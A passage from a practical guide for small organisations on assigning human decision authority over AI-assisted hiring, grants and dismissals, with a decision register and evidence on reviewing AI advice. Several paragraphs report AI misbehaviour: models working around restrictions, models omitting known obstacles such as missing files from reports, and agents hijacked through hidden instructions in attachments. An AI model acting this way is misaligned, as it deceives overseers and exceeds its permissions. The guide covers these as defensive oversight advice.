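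The state's civil-rights rules matter more to a small employer. They apply whether the software advises or decides, so a director who reads every application carefully could still be liable for using a test that unlawfully screens out disabled candidates.

The 2024 text of Colorado's AI Act exempts employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from writing a risk-management programme and their own impact assessment. To qualify, an employer must not train the system on its own data and must use it only as the supplier intended. Candidates would still be entitled to notice, an explanation and an appeal. Colorado postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and its politicians kept debating a narrower replacement, so an employer there should check which text applies before relying on the exemption.

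New York City's law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law does not cover an employer that treats the output as one minor factor among several.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 20 of 60 men, or 33%, and 12 of 60 women, or 20%. The impact ratio for women is 20% ÷ 33%, or 0.6. The law requires the employer to publish these ratios but sets no minimum. A small employer would struggle to produce meaningful figures from one or two vacancies a year, but it can rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it has never used the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

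State rules may change again soon, because a December 2025 presidential order directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A small employer should check the current thresholds and dates with the state agency before buying a tool.

### Laws that apply whatever the tool

Older laws usually matter more to a small organisation than any rule about AI, because they apply whether the director, a chatbot or both make a decision. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers employers and service providers of every size. If the chatbot gives lower scores to applications with spelling mistakes, it may disadvantage tenants with dyslexia. The charity would have to justify that effect, and showing that the office manager had read the scores carefully would not be a defence.

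In an unfair dismissal claim, a tribunal also asks whether the employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient to dismiss, taking into account the employer's size and administrative resources. The charity can therefore run a shorter procedure than a hospital would, perhaps with the director investigating and a trustee hearing any appeal. But it still has to establish the facts, tell the worker what the problem is and listen to the reply. Most employees currently need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but from 1 January 2027 they will need only six months.

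The director who misremembered an informal remark as a written warning could therefore satisfy data-protection law and still lose at a tribunal. The director had authority, reviewed the recommendation and made the decision before telling the receptionist. A fair hearing would have let the receptionist say that there had never been a written warning.

US credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and "the system scored you too low" is not an adequate reason. A new EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. A small shop that offers customers its own credit should check these rules even if it doesn't use AI in hiring.

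Professionals remain responsible for work they sign. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a homelessness case brought through a London law centre, the papers cited five court cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to write them, and the judge did not need to decide whether that was true, because citing invented cases was improper either way. He ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

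## How can a small organisation set out who decides what?

UK law requires a person with the authority to change the result, but lets each organisation decide who that is. An office of fourteen people can set this out in a one-page decision register that lists the consequential decisions, with a decider and a deputy for each. The register also states how much AI may do, any limit of money or severity, and whom to ask when a case doesn't fit.

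Learning for Sustainability's *Developing an organisational AI policy*, a set of questions for organisations without legal or IT staff, suggests that a single page can be enough and that much of the value comes from the conversation that produces it. At the charity, that conversation would probably reveal that the director and the bookkeeper understood "get the hardship grants out" differently.

### What goes on the page

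The easiest way to find the decisions is to look at recent ones. The director could go through three months of refusal emails, payments and changes to staff hours, and ask who decided each. Learning for Sustainability suggests judging which uses of AI need closer scrutiny by whether the consequences of a mistake fall mainly on the person using the tool or on someone else. The same test works for the register.

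Many templates list tools instead of decisions. AI Impact Maine's *AI Policy Template for Small Organizations*, a 28-page guide for organisations with 10 to 250 staff, sorts tools into green, yellow and red. This helps with privacy, because staff can check where they may paste a client's details. But the charity uses the same chatbot for the newsletter and the hardship fund, so an adviser can't tell from its colour who may refuse a tenant.

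Each decision needs one decider. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on companies that build the most advanced AI, proposes putting a named person on every decision to release or expand a system, so that responsibility is not lost among committees. The paper adds that this is not meant to make one person answer for a failure of the whole institution. A housing charity has few committees, but saying "we decided not to take the case" can also hide who was responsible. The register should give both a job title, which stays valid if someone resigns, and a name, so that new staff know whom to ask.

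The deputy has the decider's full authority whenever the decider is away, so the page should define "away", for example as being on leave, ill or unresponsive for two hours. The deputy also needs access to the files and the bank without having to ask the decider for a password.

The organisation can then use one word to state how far AI may go through five steps: prepare, compare, recommend, decide or act. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, likewise treats authority as specific to each action, so permission to recommend does not include permission to approve.

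Limits are harder to set. A money limit caps what the charity can lose through a wrong approval, but it does not protect a tenant who is wrongly refused £40. The register therefore also needs a limit based on how badly a refusal would harm the tenant, and this should rest on facts that the least experienced person in the office can check. For example, the register could say that only the director can refuse someone who would be left without heat, food or medicine. A receptionist can apply that rule by asking the tenant, which is easier than judging whether a case is "sensitive" enough to go to the director.

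A lower money limit is not always safer. Suppose 60 of the charity's 600 grant applications a year ask for more than £200, and 240 ask for more than £100. A £200 limit sends the director about one application a week, and a £100 limit sends four or five. If the director has time to read only two a week properly, the £100 limit will lead to more rubber-stamping.

### The charity's register

| Decision | Decider | Deputy | AI may go as far as | Limit | If the case doesn't fit, ask |
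|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject a job applicant | Director | Casework manager | Prepare | No rejection before the decider has read the application | Chair of trustees |
| Warn or dismiss a member of staff | Director | Chair of trustees | Prepare | No dismissal before a hearing | Outside employment adviser |
| Cut someone's paid hours or cancel a shift at short notice | Director | Office manager | Recommend | No cut in pay without the worker's agreement | Chair of trustees |
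| Pay a hardship grant of up to £200, or refuse one that isn't urgent | Office manager | Casework manager | Recommend | £200 | Director |
| Pay or refuse a larger grant, or refuse any urgent one | Director | Casework manager | Recommend | £1,000 | Chair of trustees |
| Represent a tenant in court, or decline to | Casework manager | Longest-serving adviser | Compare | Same-day answer if the hearing is within seven days | Director |
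| Refer a client for health support, or not | The client's own adviser | Casework manager | Prepare | In immediate danger, call emergency services first | Director |

The table needs two rules beneath it for when people don't answer. First, if neither the decider nor the deputy answers in time, an urgent case goes to the person in the last column and everything else waits. Second, if that person doesn't answer either, whoever is handling the case chooses the option that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong, and marks the decision as temporary.

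AI may only prepare in the two rows where the director hires or dismisses, because the charity makes too few of those decisions to notice a biased tool and nobody in the office knows the job applicants. It may recommend on grants because there are twelve applications a week and the office manager, who has to open each one anyway, can ask a colleague who knows the tenant. Another charity could reasonably set these limits differently. No row allows AI to decide or act.

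The charity may also not have noticed how much it depends on the casework manager, who appears in five of the table's seven rows. If both managers and the director were away in the same week, the chair of trustees would be responsible for a great deal. A larger organisation would spread this responsibility over more people, but the charity can at least stop the director and the casework manager from taking leave at the same time.

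### An urgent request while the director is away

On a Friday afternoon, a tenant rings one of the advisers. The prepayment meter has run out, there is a baby in the flat, and the tenant needs £90. The director is away with no phone signal. The adviser gives the chatbot the request, the tenant's bank statement and the fund's criteria. It recommends refusal because the account holds £1,150 and the fund does not pay anyone with savings over £1,000. But £700 of that is rent due on Monday, and the criteria don't cover money that is about to leave the account.

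Without a register, the adviser might pass on the refusal or tell the tenant to ring back when the director returns, and either way the flat would be cold all weekend.

The adviser can see from the register that advisers neither pay nor refuse grants. The chatbot was allowed to make a recommendation, so nobody has broken a rule yet. The adviser tells the tenant that someone else will decide and ring by five, and takes the request to the office manager.

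The office manager may pay £90 but may not refuse it, because a refusal would leave a baby without heating. It is also unclear whether the fund's rules permit a payment. Under the register, the decision therefore goes to the director or, in the director's absence, the casework manager. The casework manager now has the director's authority over this grant but would rather not decide alone what counts as savings. The next person to ask is the chair of trustees, but the call goes to voicemail.

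That leaves the line at the foot of the page. If the charity pays and the tenant turns out not to qualify, it loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses, a baby spends three nights in the cold. The casework manager has the office manager pay £40, enough for about a week's heating, and leaves the decision on the other £50 to the director.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, sets out a similar procedure in its *Guidelines to use generative AI responsibly*. When staff don't know whether they may put certain information into an AI tool, a team leader can make a temporary decision or pass the question to other leaders or a specialist. Staff record the decision in a shared document, team leaders discuss it at a roughly monthly meeting, and the firm decision becomes guidance for later cases. If team leaders can't agree, executive management decides. The procedure covers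 what goes into the tools, not grants, but the temporary decision is the part a small charity most needs, because it lets someone act promptly without setting policy.

The casework manager's note to the director can be five lines long. *Who Can Say No?* suggests recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone can still undo it, and what happened afterwards. On Monday the director pays the £50 and adds a sentence to the fund's criteria saying that rent due within seven days does not count as savings. The office manager gives the chatbot the same sentence. Someone should also look for tenants whom the charity has already refused because it counted their rent money as savings.

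The adviser only had to notice that the answer was about to be no and that the heating was off, not that the savings rule was ambiguous.

### Where real policies differ

Published policies differ most on how much AI may contribute to decisions about people. Guiding North HR, a one-person personnel consultancy, has one of the strictest. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) does not let AI "decide or recommend final outcomes" in recruitment, discipline, dismissal, pay and similar matters. The *AI Policy* of the Norman Family Trust, a UK grant-making charity, bars AI from assessing or scoring grant applications, though the trust plans to review this.

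Other organisations give AI a larger role. Charity Law Group's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a Canadian template, lets AI screen applications, score candidates and triage requests if people review decisions affecting individuals and someone checks the results for discrimination. HURIDOCS's *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* (2026), from a human-rights organisation, forbids AI from making "final decisions about people". Charity Excellence's *AI Policy* (2026) is a short text that small UK charities can adapt.

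| Policy | How far AI may go in decisions about people | Who decides | Who handles doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding North HR | Stops short of recommending | Derek Carter, the owner | Derek Carter |
| The Norman Family Trust | No part in assessing grant applications | "Humans" | The grants manager takes questions |
| HURIDOCS | Stops short of the final decision | Nobody named | A staff subgroup, for sensitive material |
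| Charity Law Group | May screen, score and triage | A human member of "Personnel" | The executive director or another policy owner |
| AAIM | May recommend | "A qualified human reviewer" | An owner whom the employer names |
| Charity Excellence | Not stated | "Humans" | The trustee board, for "key AI decisions" |

Charity Law Group, AAIM and Charity Excellence publish templates, so an organisation that adopts one can add its own names.

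There is a good case for barring recommendations. A suggestion on the screen can shift the reader's judgement, as it did for participants in Wilson's hiring experiment, and a consultant who works alone has no colleague to notice. But the consultant also loses a tool that might have caught an inconsistency. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a table of scores with one name at the top is effectively a recommendation. Guiding North HR's second rule probably does more to prevent recommendations about individuals. It keeps identifiable information about clients and their employees out of general-purpose AI tools, which leaves a chatbot little basis for recommending that someone be dismissed.

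The Norman Family Trust has a similar rule against entering sensitive personal data, which expressly includes information about financial hardship. Under that rule, the invented charity's office manager could not paste any applications into an AI tool. A charity that copies a funder's policy should check whether the policy bans the charity's own main use of AI.

The HURIDOCS policy is unclear about whether AI may make recommendations. It bars AI only from making final decisions, so a manager could read it as allowing AI to rank CVs. Olgado, in *Slowing down without standing still*, describes the same policy more broadly, saying staff should not use these tools when making decisions that directly affect people, such as hiring. Two careful colleagues who each read a different one of these texts could do opposite things. The policy also uses two names for its reviewing group, the AI Governance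 Subgroup and the AI Oversight Subgroup, but it does give the name and email address of the group's coordinator.

Charity Law Group's template is stricter than UK law in prohibiting AI from making any final decision about benefits or funds. This would rule out even an automatic £40 payment to everyone who meets clear criteria. The group calls the prohibition "deliberately absolute" in its notes and warns that exceptions create human-rights and fiduciary problems. This is sound advice for a charity that can't monitor exceptions, while one that can would give up some quick payments in return for an unambiguous rule.

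The policies also differ in what they make people responsible for. DemocracyNext's *AI Policy* requires a team member to review, verify and own every output before sharing it. That works well for a research organisation's reports, because the writer can usually vouch for the text. It would not have stopped the charity's receptionist, who could have reviewed, verified and owned the refusal sent to the late job applicant without having the authority to refuse anyone.

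### Who is the human in the loop?

The promise that "a human stays in the loop" doesn't specify which human, so it could mean the receptionist or the bookkeeper who paid seven unchecked grants. The Norman Family Trust's assurance that "all funding decisions will always be made by humans" has the same gap, although its trustees and staff may well know which humans it means. A charity that runs on habit has no written record of who holds which authority, whereas a large public body can use formal job grades to interpret a vague phrase. For example, Mississippi State Personnel Board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy for Human Resources* reserves final decisions for "authorized agency officials", and an agency can presumably look up who they are.

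Charity Excellence's template promises appropriate human oversight, "with humans being responsible for making final decisions on their output". For the hardship fund, the charity could replace that clause with this one:

> The office manager decides hardship grants of up to £200, or the casework manager does if the office manager is away. Only the director, or the casework manager if the director is away, can decide larger grants or refuse an urgent request. The chatbot may summarise and score applications and suggest who to pay. The person deciding opens every application before anyone tells a tenant the result.

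On the Friday when the office manager copied the chatbot's seven names onto the payment list, five of the applications were still unopened. The office manager could claim to have followed the original clause, because a human approved the list, but would know that approving it with applications unopened broke the new one.

Besides being named, the decider needs the power and information that the ICO asks for in its draft. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* recommends that the decider also see any objections and be able to ask for further checks. The new clause requires the decider to open the file, but the charity has to give them time to do so.

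### Settings that back the rule

People forget written rules on busy days. A setting keeps working without anyone's attention, at least until an update changes it.

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to one folder | The chatbot altering a client's record | A summary that leaves something out |
| Drafts that a person must send | Refusals going out by themselves | The wrong person pressing "send" |
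| No payment or account powers | The chatbot paying tenants | The bookkeeper copying its list |
| Automatic rejection switched off | Software turning applicants away | A director who never opens the low-scoring files |

The right-hand column is mostly about people, so the charity should adjust staff permissions too. Drafts of grant refusals can go to the office manager's mailbox instead of a shared one. If the bank offers a second approval on payments, the charity can require it for those above £200. The bookkeeper can then prepare these payments, but only the director or the casework manager can release them.

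Recruitment software that an organisation buys needs the most attention because it may reject low-scoring applicants before a recruiter can review them, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) points out that the people involved at later stages can't reconsider those applicants.

AAIM tells employers not to assume that human review is happening. It advises them to ask the supplier in writing what the system does, then either disable automatic rejection or require a documented human review before any rejection. They should also keep the answers and repeat the exercise periodically. The charity could test the system by submitting a deliberately weak application under an invented name and checking whether a rejection arrives. The director should decide the settings, though the receptionist can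 be the one to change them. The list should also open in date order with every applicant visible, because switching off rejection achieves little if the screen still hides the bottom eighty.

AI agents need tighter limits because they can act on their own output. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes an imaginary organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made them. The agencies wrote for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and a charity of fourteen is a less tempting target. But its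 staff open attachments from strangers all day, and one could contain hidden instructions to the AI. An agent that can read every client's file and send email could then leak those files. Limiting it to reading a single folder would expose much less information and leave it no way to send any out.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and setting them to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. None of the seven decisions in the charity's register would count as low-risk. Charity Law Group's template is more permissive, but by default an agent needs human confirmation before it emails anyone outside the charity, moves money, accepts a contract or changes a record about a person.

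Withholding a power from an AI tool is safer than granting it and instructing the tool not to use it, because AI models sometimes work around restrictions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own models have done this, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found.

Someone also has to be able to switch the agent off. In a post republished by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says it wants organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to anything real, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre considers an agent unready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Charity Law Group adds that someone should test the off switch at the start and at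 each review. A small office can add a line to the page naming who can switch the agent off and a deputy, because the agent keeps running when its owner is away.

### Sole owners, founders and delay

A register is least useful to someone who works alone. At Guiding North HR, Derek Carter approves the tools, uses them, checks the output, reviews the policy and receives any complaints. Naming him is honest and tells clients who is accountable, but every row would list him and no deputy.

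A sole owner can make up for some of this by stopping AI a step earlier than a larger office would, as Carter does, and by waiting until the next morning before doing anything irreversible. Learning for Sustainability suggests stating openly which expertise is missing and where the organisation would go for advice. A shopkeeper with one employee, for example, could write down an employment adviser's number before any dispute over dismissal arises. A friend in the same trade can look at an anonymised version of a hard case. Neither the adviser nor the friend can overrule the owner, so the person affected still depends on the owner's willingness to listen.

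Founders with staff have a different problem. They may write someone else's name on the page and then keep making the decisions themselves. *The Delegation of Decision Rights* (2016) reports an experiment in which superiors delegated less often than they should according to economic theory. The experiment didn't test whether people respect a list they have already signed, but founders will recognise the tendency. Suppose the charity's director meets a tenant at a bus stop and promises £150. Under the register, that decision belongs to the office manager, who can hardly refuse now. After two or three such promises, staff will conclude that the register applies to everyone except the director.

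A charity's trustees can raise this with its director, but nobody inside a private firm has authority over its owner. Requiring a second approval at the bank helps in both cases, because the founder has to ask a colleague before the money moves. *Who Can Say No?* proposes protecting people who object by giving their names only to an outside supervisor. In an office of fourteen, everyone knows who objected, so protection depends on how the founder behaves the first time someone does.

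Having a deputy reduces delay, which is the usual argument against these arrangements. Suppose the director is away one working day in five. With no deputy, one urgent case in five has to wait. With a deputy who is away just as often, one in 25 does, provided that their absences are unrelated. That share would be higher if both took the same Christmas break, and lower if they took turns being away.

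A register can also cause delay by sending too much to one person. Charity Law Group's notes warn that if every tool needs the approval of a director who can't get through her inbox, the result is "a policy that gets ignored". Charity Excellence's template sends all key AI decisions to the trustee board. A board that meets every few months can choose which tools to buy, but if staff think the rule also covers decisions made with AI's help, the tenant with the empty meter could wait until the next meeting. A charity that adopts the template should specify whether the rule covers those decisions, because the template doesn't.

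### Does writing it down change what people do?

There is little evidence on this. No trial seems to have given some small organisations a written list of who decides what and compared them with others that had none. The published policies describe what staff should do but don't include results showing whether they do it.

Written rules are not always followed. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO required managers to review every candidate's score, but the managers still concentrated on the high ones. Andon Market had a clear attendance policy, but its AI manager didn't look it up until someone asked. According to Charity Law Group's notes, the most common failure of AI policies is that they exist on paper but nobody has been trained in them. That is one practitioner's experience, without figures, but it fits Makridis's finding that employees seem to learn an employer's AI strategy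 more from everyday management than from formal policy.

These failures mostly concern rules about how carefully to do a job. A register records whose job it is, which people may find easier to follow, and setting one up takes a fourteen-person charity about an afternoon. AlgorithmWatch relies on guidance and individual judgement instead of strict rules, but says this works only if staff share the organisation's concern about the risks, and recommends clearer and stricter rules otherwise. The bookkeeper paid seven unchecked grants despite caring, as staff at a housing charity probably do, so the stricter approach looks better for decisions about people, even in a well-meaning office.

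The director can ask all fourteen staff separately who makes each of the seven decisions, much as Rogers and Blenko asked the carmaker's managers, before drawing up the page and again three months later. If more answers match the second time, that would show that staff know the register. To find out whether they follow it, the director can look up the last twenty refusals and ask who decided each one.

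## How should the decider work with the AI's advice?

The decider should read the case and write down a provisional view before looking at the AI's recommendation. Someone who starts with the recommendation has no view of their own to compare it with.

Suppose a tenant asks the charity's hardship fund for £150 to hire a van and move out of a damp flat. Refusing would not leave anyone without heat, food or medicine, so the register allows the office manager to approve or refuse the request.

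| Step | What the office manager does |
|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | Uses the fund's written rules: no grants to people with savings over £1,000, but rent due within seven days doesn't count as savings |
| Read the source material | Reads the application and the bank statement, which shows £1,240 |
| Note a provisional view | Writes "Refuse, savings over £1,000" |
| See the AI's comparison | Opens the chatbot's page, which lists £450 of rent due in four days |
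| Look for what would change the view | Finds the standing order on the statement's second page and subtracts it, leaving £790 |
| Decide | Pays the £150 |
| Record the reasons | Writes "Paid. £790 after rent. Would have refused if the rent had been due in a fortnight" |

Here the chatbot was right about something the office manager had missed. Writing the note first still helped, because the manager knew which figure the refusal depended on and could check it in a minute. Twelve applications a week, at about six minutes each, take a little over an hour.

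The evidence for these steps is uneven. The case for setting the criteria first is mostly common sense, but *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) illustrates it. The researchers gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT identical information about eleven pension products. GPT-4 Turbo leaned towards products with high past returns and higher risk, while GPT-4o gave more weight to safer ones. Neither was simply wrong, because the right amount of risk depends on the saver. Both models are now old, but if a charity hasn't decided how much savings should count, a software update could change who gets its grants.

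A provisional view can also be "I don't know yet". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. A financial reward for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%. An office manager who has already written "can't tell who pays the rent" has a reason to ring the tenant, even if the chatbot then gives a confident answer.

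To find reasons to change their provisional view, the manager can ask the chatbot for the strongest cases for paying and for refusing, with page numbers. It is better not to mention the provisional view when asking, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The record can be short. Lumbroso recommends noting the options, the recommendation, the reason, the decider's confidence and a "falsifier", the condition that would have changed the choice. The examples come mostly from Lumbroso's own software projects and have no comparison group, so they show that people can keep such records but not whether the records improve decisions. For a £150 grant, the reason and the falsifier are probably enough.

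### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots interrupted their own quick judgements long before AI. Both use checklists, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying AI advice. The researchers showed 199 online participants in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for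 the advice, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% if they had to think first (both figures are worked back from the averages). That gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real and the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, thinking first would slightly lower overall accuracy, from about 66% to 63%. It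 would still be worth doing where following a bad recommendation does more harm than ignoring a good one, as with a wrongly refused grant.

The three interruptions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down a view works better than a short wait. For a small office, the written note is more practical because a colleague can look at it later.

Having to think first protected participants from wrong advice but made the task less pleasant. They rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when they didn't have to think first. Their desire to use the system frequently fell from 3.78 to 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance. In general, people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Riva, another researcher, suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*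 that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate more friction than consumers would. That seems plausible for a grants officer with twelve cases a week, but less so for a director with 120 CVs.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a hint of this difference. In their study, thinking first helped both groups spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, leaving out the recommendation altogether kept people's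 standards steadier but took longer.

A provisional note is therefore a precaution that takes little effort and has some evidence behind it. It probably won't make up for a reviewer being tired or uninterested, and a charity can't choose its office manager by how much they enjoy working through problems.

### What explanations improve

Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to find. Lumbroso describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The carbohydrate experiment fits this pattern. The people who got only 8% of the answers right when the AI was wrong saw an explanation every time.

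Explanations do help when checking the answer takes less work than finding it. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only under that condition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation, which the researchers hoped would make people think, protected them from wrong suggestions better than no explanation, but a full explanation worked better still. This may be because anyone can check a full explanation of a route by adding up the distances.

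Research on chatbots supports this. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Lumbroso also cites, found that explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

The office manager should ask the chatbot where each fact comes from, not for a paragraph of reasons. "Rent of £450 due on the 3rd, statement page 2" takes ten seconds to check, while checking "The applicant shows limited financial need" takes as long as reading the whole application.

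A tool's account of its own fairness is even harder to check. Daish and colleagues simulated the bias charts in their parole experiment, so they controlled how much bias participants saw. An office manager who asks a chatbot whether it treated all the tenants fairly gets only a sentence, with no comparable data to support it.

### Missing files

Page references help the decider check what a summary contains, but not what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety overview, which describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

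Suppose the charity gives the chatbot read-only access to the hardship fund's folder. A tenant has sent six attachments, and the chatbot can't open the one that shows a benefit has stopped. If it mentions the problem, the office manager opens the file. If it doesn't, the manager gets a fluent summary of five documents and has no reason to suspect there was a sixth.

The manager can guard against this by counting the attachments in the folder and asking the chatbot to list every file it read and every file it couldn't open. The count has to come from the folder, because the chatbot's list may have the same gap as its summary. Lumbroso also requires AI agents to end each report with what they did not verify. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to report missing files is therefore worth adding, though it may work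 less well in other software.

OpenAI's finding concerns models carrying out tasks, so a charity that pastes text into a chat window is probably less exposed to the problem than one that lets a chatbot fetch its own files. The new models are better than older ones at many other things. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily need less checking, and a decider who has read the attachments knows there were six without relying on the model's account.

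### Twelve hours of reading and three hours to do it

If the director spends five minutes reading each job application and one minute writing a provisional note, the 120 applications for the adviser post will take twelve hours. A director with only three hours can spend 90 seconds on each application or read only 30 of them properly.

| Option | Total staff time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower criteria that a person fixes beforehand | 3 hours, if they exclude 90 people | May exclude good candidates whom nobody reads |
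| More reviewers | 12 hours, or 3 hours each for four people | Readers may apply different standards |
| An openly automated stage with an appeal | About 10½ hours | The software decides, and only people who appeal get a human review |

The criteria have to be facts that an applicant can confirm with a yes or no, and the charity should list them in the advertisement. Requiring the right to work in the UK is easy to justify. Requiring three years' paid advice work might cut the number of applications to 30, but it would exclude a volunteer who has run a tenants' group for a decade, and it could disadvantage people who took time out to raise children. Criteria invented after the applications arrive are worse, because the director may choose them to suit a favourite.

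Extra reviewers need authority as well as time. If a colleague reads 30 applications and the director rejects whoever the colleague advises against, the director is rubber-stamping the colleague's advice instead of the tool's. The charity's register also forbids rejecting an application before the decider has read it. The director would therefore have to name the extra readers as deciders for this vacancy, each with the power to reject the applications they read.

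Automating the first stage saves only about an hour and a half, because the charity must then explain rejections and carry out reviews. It would still spend three hours reading the 30 applications the software picks, four and a half explaining 90 rejections at three minutes each, and three on nine twenty-minute reviews. The director might still prefer this because the reviews would come later. The charity would have to change its register, which allows AI only to prepare material in hiring, and meet the legal conditions for automated decisions. If it does all this openly, applicants at least know that software rejected them and can object, which they can't do if a director rejects 90 applications without opening them.

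For a single vacancy, combining the first two options is probably best. If 30 people answer no to the right-to-work question, 90 applications remain, and the director, the casework manager and an experienced adviser can read 30 each in three hours. They should all begin with the same five applications and compare notes to see whether one of them is much stricter than the others. This adds about twenty minutes each.

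### Checking that the review is real

A director who wants to know whether the office manager really reviews the chatbot's advice might count how often the manager overrules it. With few decisions, the count shows very little. Suppose the manager has followed the chatbot in 20 cases out of 20. If the manager's true override rate is r, the chance of seeing no overrides in 20 independent cases is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

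r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so the result is still compatible with a manager who overrules the chatbot up to about 14% of the time. It would take 59 cases without an override to bring that limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The charity reaches 59 grant decisions in five weeks but might not reach 59 dismissals in a century.

Even a perfect reviewer can have a record with no overrides. If the chatbot is wrong in one case in ten and the manager catches every mistake, there is still a 12% chance that 20 cases will contain no mistakes. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to overrule some good advice.

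Planted errors test the reviewer more directly. The director takes ten closed or invented cases, alters the chatbot's page in five of them, perhaps by removing a court date, and asks the manager to decide all ten. The five unaltered cases matter as much, because without them a manager who distrusted every page would get full marks. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the director should never plant an error in a live case, where a tenant could lose money if nobody caught it.

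Peh and colleagues, who are designing tests of how well people work with AI, warn against using cases that the AI can handle alone. If the chatbot gets 18 of 20 test cases right, someone who just copies it scores 90%. They also treat serious failures separately from the average score. One medical school found that many students with high overall marks in a practical exam had missed actions essential to the patient's safety. Similarly, an adviser could spot four typing errors but miss an eviction date. Tests with few cases are also imprecise. A manager who catches all five planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%.

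A colleague can find wrongly rejected applicants by rereading some of the rejected applications without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Mixing in a few successful applications keeps the colleague from knowing that every applicant was rejected. Suppose four of 80 rejected applicants deserved an interview. A random sample of ten would miss all four 58% of the time, compared with 6% for a sample of 40. For a charity with one vacancy, reading 40 takes another four hours.

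The colleague can do better by starting with cases close to the line, where mistakes are more likely. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the experts who checked AI marking also preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses rather than check everything. The colleague should still check a few cases from the very bottom, because a tool that misreads one kind of document can put a strong application there. When two readers disagree, they should go back to the file together, because the first isn't necessarily wrong.

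The easiest check is to ask the decider to explain a past case. The director picks a refusal from last month, gives the office manager the application without the chatbot's page, and asks which facts settled it and what would have changed the answer. Peh and colleagues likewise propose switching the AI off to test what people understand. A fluent answer isn't enough, since the German loan officers also gave customers plausible reasons that weren't necessarily the system's. The director should ask about a detail that is in the file but not in the chatbot's summary.

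Lumbroso proposes a test of the written record that would suit a small office. A second person reads the record and predicts what the decision would have been if one fact had been different. For example, a colleague who reads "Paid. £790 after rent" can work out that the request would have been refused if there had been another £300 in the account.

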